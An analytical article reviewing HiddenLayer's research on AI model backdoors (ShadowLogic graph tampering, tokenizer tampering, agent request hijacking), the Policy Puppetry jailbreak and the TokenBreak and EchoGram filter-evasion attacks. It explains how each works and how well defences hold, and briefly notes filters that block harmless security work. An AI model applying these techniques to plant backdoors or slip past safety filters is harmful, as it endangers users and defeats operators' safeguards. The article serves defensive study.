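It is unclear whether criminals use the method. A scanner from the security company Protect AI has flagged ONNX and TensorFlow models on Hugging Face as containing architectural backdoors, including a public file called SoccerTwos. Childress and colleagues call these findings confirmed examples in one place, but elsewhere say that no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger the suspicious branches. The second description is safer because harmless models can also contain unusual branches.

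### Finding an altered graph

In 2024 HiddenLayer warned of "undetectable backdoors" that would make a model's outputs "inherently unreliable". A year later Schulz and colleagues wrote that comparing graphs gives "a low-cost early-warning signal of tampering". Both statements can be true, depending on the detection method. Ordinary testing will usually miss the backdoor, but the attacker has to add operations to the graph, and a program that compares the file with a trusted original will find them.

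Finding a backdoor is harder without a trusted original of the model. Langford and colleagues gave 11 computer science students and researchers two minutes to look for suspicious parts in a model's code. They found the backdoor in 37% of the cases where there was one, and often suspected harmless parts instead. Langford and colleagues acknowledged that the study was too small for firm statistics, and the participants read code, not finished graphs. Langford's team recommended checking the finished graph, but warned that some innocent models look as if they contain a backdoor. HiddenLayer sells a scanner for this purpose. Ring and Divyanshu showed it flagging their altered model, but did not report how often it misses backdoors or raises false alarms.

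To address the backdoors they had studied, Küchler and colleagues wrote a free program that analyses a model's graph to prove that one user's input cannot affect another user's answer. When they ran it on models from Hugging Face, it found more than 200 that accidentally leaked information between users. The proof covers only that kind of leak, so the program would not detect a branch that makes a model label a dog as a fish.

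Schulz and colleagues recommend three defences, all of which depend on knowing what the correct graph looks like. First, publishers should digitally sign the whole graph as well as the weights, so that users can check who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. Second, the AI community should keep a public registry of hashes for trusted models. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. Third, companies should compare graphs automatically each time they deploy a model and have a person look at any difference.

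They also wrote that traditional checksums, which are simple hashes, are "ineffective" against ShadowLogic. This is true only of a checksum that covers just the weights, because one that covers the complete file would change with the graph. In May 2026, Schulz told the news site Dark Reading that checksums and signatures work if a model has already been proven safe, according to an article that Blizine (2026) reposted.

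That condition is the main weakness of these defences. A signature can show that a file came from a certain publisher, but a dishonest publisher can sign a backdoored model. Legitimate changes, such as converting a model or speeding it up, can also alter its graph, so every approved version would need its own registry entry.

Tools for signing models already existed when the paper came out. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, had announced one that April for OpenSSF, a foundation that works on the security of open-source software. The tool can sign models of any format and size. Wickens, the first author of the 2024 post, was one of the project's leaders. Maruseac and colleagues want users to check the signature when a model reaches a site such as Hugging Face and again before each use. That September, an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI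 (CoSAI), approved its own paper, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), which aims for tamper-proof records of how a model was made.

Schulz and colleagues told the ONNX team about ShadowLogic before publishing their paper, in which they complained that the format has no built-in integrity checks. ONNX (2026) has since published a description of the threats its software should withstand, which does not mention ShadowLogic. The project accepts responsibility for malicious files that corrupt a computer's memory or try to read other files, but does not promise to catch a valid graph that gives wrong answers. Its checking tool looks mainly for files that break the format's rules, and a graph with a backdoor can follow all of those rules. The project signs its own software releases, but the document contains no plan for signing models.

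This division of responsibility is reasonable, since ONNX cannot determine which answers a model's owner wants. But it leaves people who publish and download models to do the checking, and they need to check more than the graph. *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes an attack that changes only an image model's weights. The clean and altered graphs have the same 49 operations in the same order, and the files are the same size, so comparing the graphs alone would not reveal the change.

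HiddenLayer's researchers have continued this work. In *Agentic ShadowLogic*, Divyanshu (2026) altered the graph of a model that uses tools so that it sent its web requests through an attacker's server while the user saw a normal answer. In *Tokenizer Tampering*, Divyanshu (2026) left the weights and graph unchanged and edited the file for the tokenizer, which converts between text and the pieces a model works with. This turned a harmless command into one that deleted a file.

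## Policy Puppetry and TokenBreak as tests of chatbots and text filters

Unlike ShadowLogic, two attacks that Schulz and his colleagues published in 2025 only require an attacker to send text. The Policy Puppetry jailbreak targets the chatbot itself, and TokenBreak targets the filters that companies put in front of chatbots and email inboxes.

### Policy Puppetry

Policy Puppetry works because a model can mistake a user's text for rules it must follow. In April 2025, McCauley, Yeung, Jason Martin and Schulz reported in *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs* that the technique had worked on every model in their table.

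The table lists 21 models from eight providers. It marks 18 as bypassed and the other three as bypassed "with minor adjustments". Those three were OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, all reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The researchers thought the more advanced reasoning models were slightly more resistant, although DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model, needed no adjustment.

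A "yes" in the table could mean that the attack worked every time or once in 50 tries, because HiddenLayer didn't report the number of attempts or the success rates. It published examples of harmful replies from seven of the 21 models. It also wrote that some changes produced "more consistent results" for the worst requests, so the basic version presumably failed at times. The results for the 21 models also aren't independent, since 11 of the models came from OpenAI and Meta, and models from one company tend to have similar training.

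HiddenLayer's researchers also didn't report checking whether the harmful answers were correct. They warned that "anyone with a keyboard" could now ask how to enrich uranium, but a chatbot that agrees to explain may still explain it badly. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, likewise cautions that a model's compliance in the institute's jailbreak tests doesn't show that the information is accurate or that a novice could use it. But the institute also found that the best models had far surpassed people with PhDs on its biology questions, so a model that complies is now more likely to be right than earlier models were.

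In a separate test, the researchers told a healthcare chatbot they had built to answer any request for medical advice with a fixed refusal, but the attack still got it to produce a treatment plan. A modified version made many leading models reveal their system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator gives a chatbot, but it didn't work on the more advanced reasoning models. The researchers listed this leak alongside weapons and self-harm as a violation of safety policies. Anthropic, by contrast, doesn't count the leak of a system prompt as a cybersecurity risk, doesn't try to prevent it and publishes its own prompts. A business that had put confidential details in its system prompt would have more reason to worry.

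### The claim to be first

McCauley and colleagues called their technique both universal and transferable. They used "universal" to mean that it could extract any kind of harmful content from a particular model, and "transferable" to mean that it could extract particular harmful content from any model. Their evidence that it was transferable is better, since the prompt worked without changes on 18 of the 21 models. To show that it was universal, they would have needed to try many kinds of request on each model, and the table doesn't record which requests they tried.

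They also wrote that earlier jailbreaks were not universal and "almost never transferable". But in 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues had published "Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models". They used a program to search for strings of text that would overcome the refusals of openly available models. The same strings also worked on chatbots from OpenAI and Google and, much less often, on Anthropic's Claude. The paper also introduced AdvBench, which Schulz and colleagues later used to test ShadowLogic on language models.

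In their conclusion, McCauley and colleagues claimed more narrowly that theirs was the first "post-instruction hierarchy" bypass to work on almost all leading models. The instruction hierarchy, a training method OpenAI described in 2024, teaches a model to rank instructions by source. The developer's or operator's instructions rank above the user's, and the user's rank above anything in a web page or document the model reads. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranked source.

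This qualifier mainly indicates that the attack came after the method was introduced, which excludes the 2023 attack. McCauley and colleagues didn't show that the other seven providers had trained their models with that method. A model should also refuse to help with a chemical weapon whether or not an operator has told it to, so a jailbreak of that kind only partly tests the hierarchy. The attack seems new in that one readable prompt, which needed no special software to produce, worked on so many companies' models.

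The press mostly repeated the broad version of the claim. SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to ‘Policy Puppetry’ Prompt Injection Attack* attributed it to HiddenLayer in the text but stated it as fact in the headline. TechSpective's *One Prompt Can Bypass Every Major LLM's Safeguards* (2025) did the same, though the wording in the article is "nearly every major LLM".

### Whether models can monitor themselves

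McCauley and colleagues concluded that language models are "incapable of truly self-monitoring for dangerous content" and therefore need additional security tools, such as the platform HiddenLayer sells.

There is a reasonable case for this. The eight providers trained their models separately, with different data and methods, and the same weakness appeared in all of them, so one company's carelessness can't explain it. A model also has to process an attacker's text to evaluate it, and the text may change the evaluation. Training can add refusals for attacks that developers know about, but attackers can look for others.

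But the tests showed only that the models' refusals could fail. "Incapable" means that no amount of better training would make them reliable, and a table of models from one month can't establish that. The three that needed adjustments were harder to fool than the others, which hints that better training could make models reliable.

Later results count against the strong claim. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes tests of the model without the usual outside filters, which is close to a direct test of whether a model can protect itself. In tests where a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, Astra resisted 99.99% of the time. This is the published measurement closest to the weakness behind Policy Puppetry, which HiddenLayer had called "difficult to patch". In other tests, which used jailbreaks meant to obtain help with cyberattacks, OpenAI reported that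 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The first figure probably overstates the model's resistance. OpenAI generated those attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra to resist, so the test resembled the training. The company's jailbreak tests are better because half the prompts in its fixed sets came from an attacker that it had kept out of training. An outside firm, Gray Swan, got less favorable results with 1,810 attacks hidden in material that an agent reads while it works. With 15 attempts at each scenario, an attacker would succeed an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Even against Astra, an attacker who can keep trying without penalty has a good chance of succeeding.

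Models can therefore monitor themselves much better than HiddenLayer concluded, but not well enough to be the only safeguard against dangerous requests. Developers use other safeguards too. OpenAI combines trained refusals with filters and later checks for misuse, and Anthropic calls its filters "one piece in a broader set of safeguards", which also includes safety training and limits on who has access.

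### Universal jailbreaks since 2025

Nobody seems to have published a retest of Policy Puppetry on current models. Developers usually train against attacks once they are public, so the original prompt may well fail now, but that is a guess. There is much better evidence on whether anyone can still find any universal jailbreak.

The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models, had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by December 2025. The institute calls a jailbreak "universal" if it overrides a system's safeguards across a range of harmful requests, even if it doesn't work on any other company's system. The finding therefore supports HiddenLayer's claim that one technique can work across many harmful requests, but not its claim that the same technique works across different companies' systems.

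Jailbreaking some models now takes much more effort. The institute compared two models released six months apart, and its experts needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the second. Xander Davies of the institute gave what appear to be the underlying times in a talk that month, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). The team broke the first model in about ten minutes with a public attack it already knew, and needed more than seven hours for the second.

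HiddenLayer had warned of a "point-and-shoot approach" that works on any model, even one the attacker can't identify. Only the first model fits that description. Progress is uneven, though, and companies defend some subjects much more heavily than others. Davies also reported that jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, and that models whose weights anyone can download were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

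Davies also addressed the idea that smarter models would learn to recognise attacks by themselves. The institute found only a weak link between a model's general ability and its resistance to jailbreaks, and Davies credited the improvement to effort and investment. This supports HiddenLayer's view that models don't automatically become safer as they become more capable. It also makes the word "incapable" look too strong, because investment did make a difference.

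Attackers have improved too. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which could reduce the need for hours of expert work. Later that year its experts tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, found a universal jailbreak that drew out forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including when the model worked as an agent over several turns.

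Anthropic has reported a better result for its own model Claude Fable 5.1, saying it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak." That does not rule out less serious ones. Anthropic also set the model's filters to block some harmless requests as a precaution.

People don't always agree on whether a jailbreak has happened, partly because chatbot systems can have several components. A hacker announced a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch in June 2026, but Anthropic replied that it was not a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. When Fable 5's filters detect a cybersecurity request, Anthropic passes it to an older, weaker model, so an answer on a forbidden subject doesn't by itself prove that the filters failed.

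Anthropic has since drafted a scale that rates the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks by how much they add to what an attacker could already do, how many different tasks they work on, and how easy they are to use and to find. If a jailbreak scores zero on the first criterion, the assessment ends, however universal the jailbreak is. The same reasoning applies to Policy Puppetry, although most of its targets lay outside cybersecurity. HiddenLayer had good evidence that the technique was easy to use, and made it easy to find by publishing it. But without checking the chatbots' answers, nobody can say how much the technique would have helped someone trying to cause harm.

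### TokenBreak

A company can put a separate filter in front of a model to catch attacks the model might miss. Many filters are text classifiers, small models that sort text into classes such as "attack" and "harmless". In June 2025 Schulz, Yeung and Kieran Evans introduced TokenBreak, an attack that makes such a filter misclassify a text that its intended reader can still understand. The filters at risk include those for prompt injection, abuse and spam.

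The weakness lies in the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary before the classifier processes it. In training, the classifier learns which tokens tend to appear in attacks or spam. A small change to a word can make the tokenizer split it in a different place, so the classifier never receives the token that would have revealed the attack. The filter then approves the message, which still works as intended on its target because a person or a large language model can recognise the altered word.

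Whether this succeeds depends on how the tokenizer splits words. The attack worked on classifiers that use Byte Pair Encoding (BPE) or WordPiece, two common types of tokenizer, and failed on those that use a third, Unigram. BPE starts from single characters and joins them into larger pieces in an order fixed in advance. WordPiece takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of a word, then does the same with the rest. Neither revises earlier steps, so one odd character can disrupt how the whole word is split. Unigram compares different ways of splitting the word and picks the most probable, so it is more likely to keep the familiar part in one piece.

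Models in the same family normally use the same type of tokenizer, so anyone who knows a filter's model family can predict whether the attack might work. BERT, a Google language model that many classifiers are based on, uses WordPiece. RoBERTa, Meta's version of BERT, uses BPE, and recent versions of Microsoft's DeBERTa use Unigram. Attackers can use this information, but a company can also easily check it when choosing a filter.

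Replacing a filter's tokenizer would normally mean retraining the filter, which has learned to work with particular tokens. Schulz, Yeung and Evans proposed a defence that avoids retraining. A Unigram tokenizer splits the text first, and the filter's own tokenizer then processes the pieces, so the revealing part of a word is more likely to stay intact. An attacker who knew about the extra step could still look for changes that defeat both tokenizers, though fewer changes would do so and leave the text readable.

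TokenBreak is better explained than Policy Puppetry. The TokenBreak paper identifies a cause and uses it to predict which filters will fail, and anyone can check that prediction on a classifier they can download. A Unigram filter resists this attack but may have other faults, and a filter with a vulnerable tokenizer won't misread every altered message.

### Filters as one layer among several

In April 2025 Schulz and his co-authors argued that models need outside monitoring tools. In June he and two colleagues showed that a common kind of monitoring tool can fail. In November Schulz and Yeung (2025) found in *EchoGram* that adding short, often meaningless strings to a prompt could reverse a filter's verdict, either hiding an attack or raising a false alarm. The filters they fooled included an older version of HiddenLayer's own and one built on a language model, so the weakness isn't limited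 to text classifiers.

*Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs* includes a picture of HiddenLayer's product detecting Policy Puppetry, but gives no figures for missed attacks or false alarms. A company can easily make its filter recognise an attack that it invented. *PICO* (2025), a proposal for keeping trusted instructions separate from users' text, uses Policy Puppetry as a worked example and warns that it could get past simple keyword filters as well as a model's trained refusals.

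Filters and refusals can both fail, but using them together may still help. Suppose a model resists nine attacks in ten and a filter catches nine in ten. If their failures were unrelated, only one attack in a hundred would get past both. OpenAI relies on this effect when it writes that its filters make a jailbreak "much more difficult" than in its tests of the model alone.

The failures are often related, however, because an attacker can work on one layer at a time. Schulz and Yeung noted that their strings changed the filter's verdict without disrupting the attack on the model behind it, so someone with a working jailbreak could add a string to get it past the filter. They also argued that a string that gets past one filter may get past others, because many filters are trained on similar public collections of attacks. They supported this with a string that worked on both a small and a larger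 version of Qwen3Guard, an open filter, but two versions of the same filter are weak evidence about filters from different companies.

Extra layers therefore help most when they differ. Two filters with different tokenizers are less likely to misread the same word, and a check on the model's answer can catch what a check on the question missed. A company can also suspend an account after repeated attempts, so that an attacker cannot keep trying without consequence. To find out what each layer contributes, OpenAI let the AI Security Institute switch off some of the company's biosecurity safeguards during testing and attack the others separately.

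Every added filter also blocks some harmless requests. Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 stop a large share of low-risk security work, such as scanning public systems, to reduce the chance of letting something dangerous through.

The institute's tests best show what layered defenses achieve in practice. Its experts broke systems that had both trained refusals and filters, but the best-defended ones took them hours, while others had taken minutes. The extra time will deter many casual attackers but does much less against a determined group, which needs to find a universal jailbreak only once and can then reuse it until the company notices.
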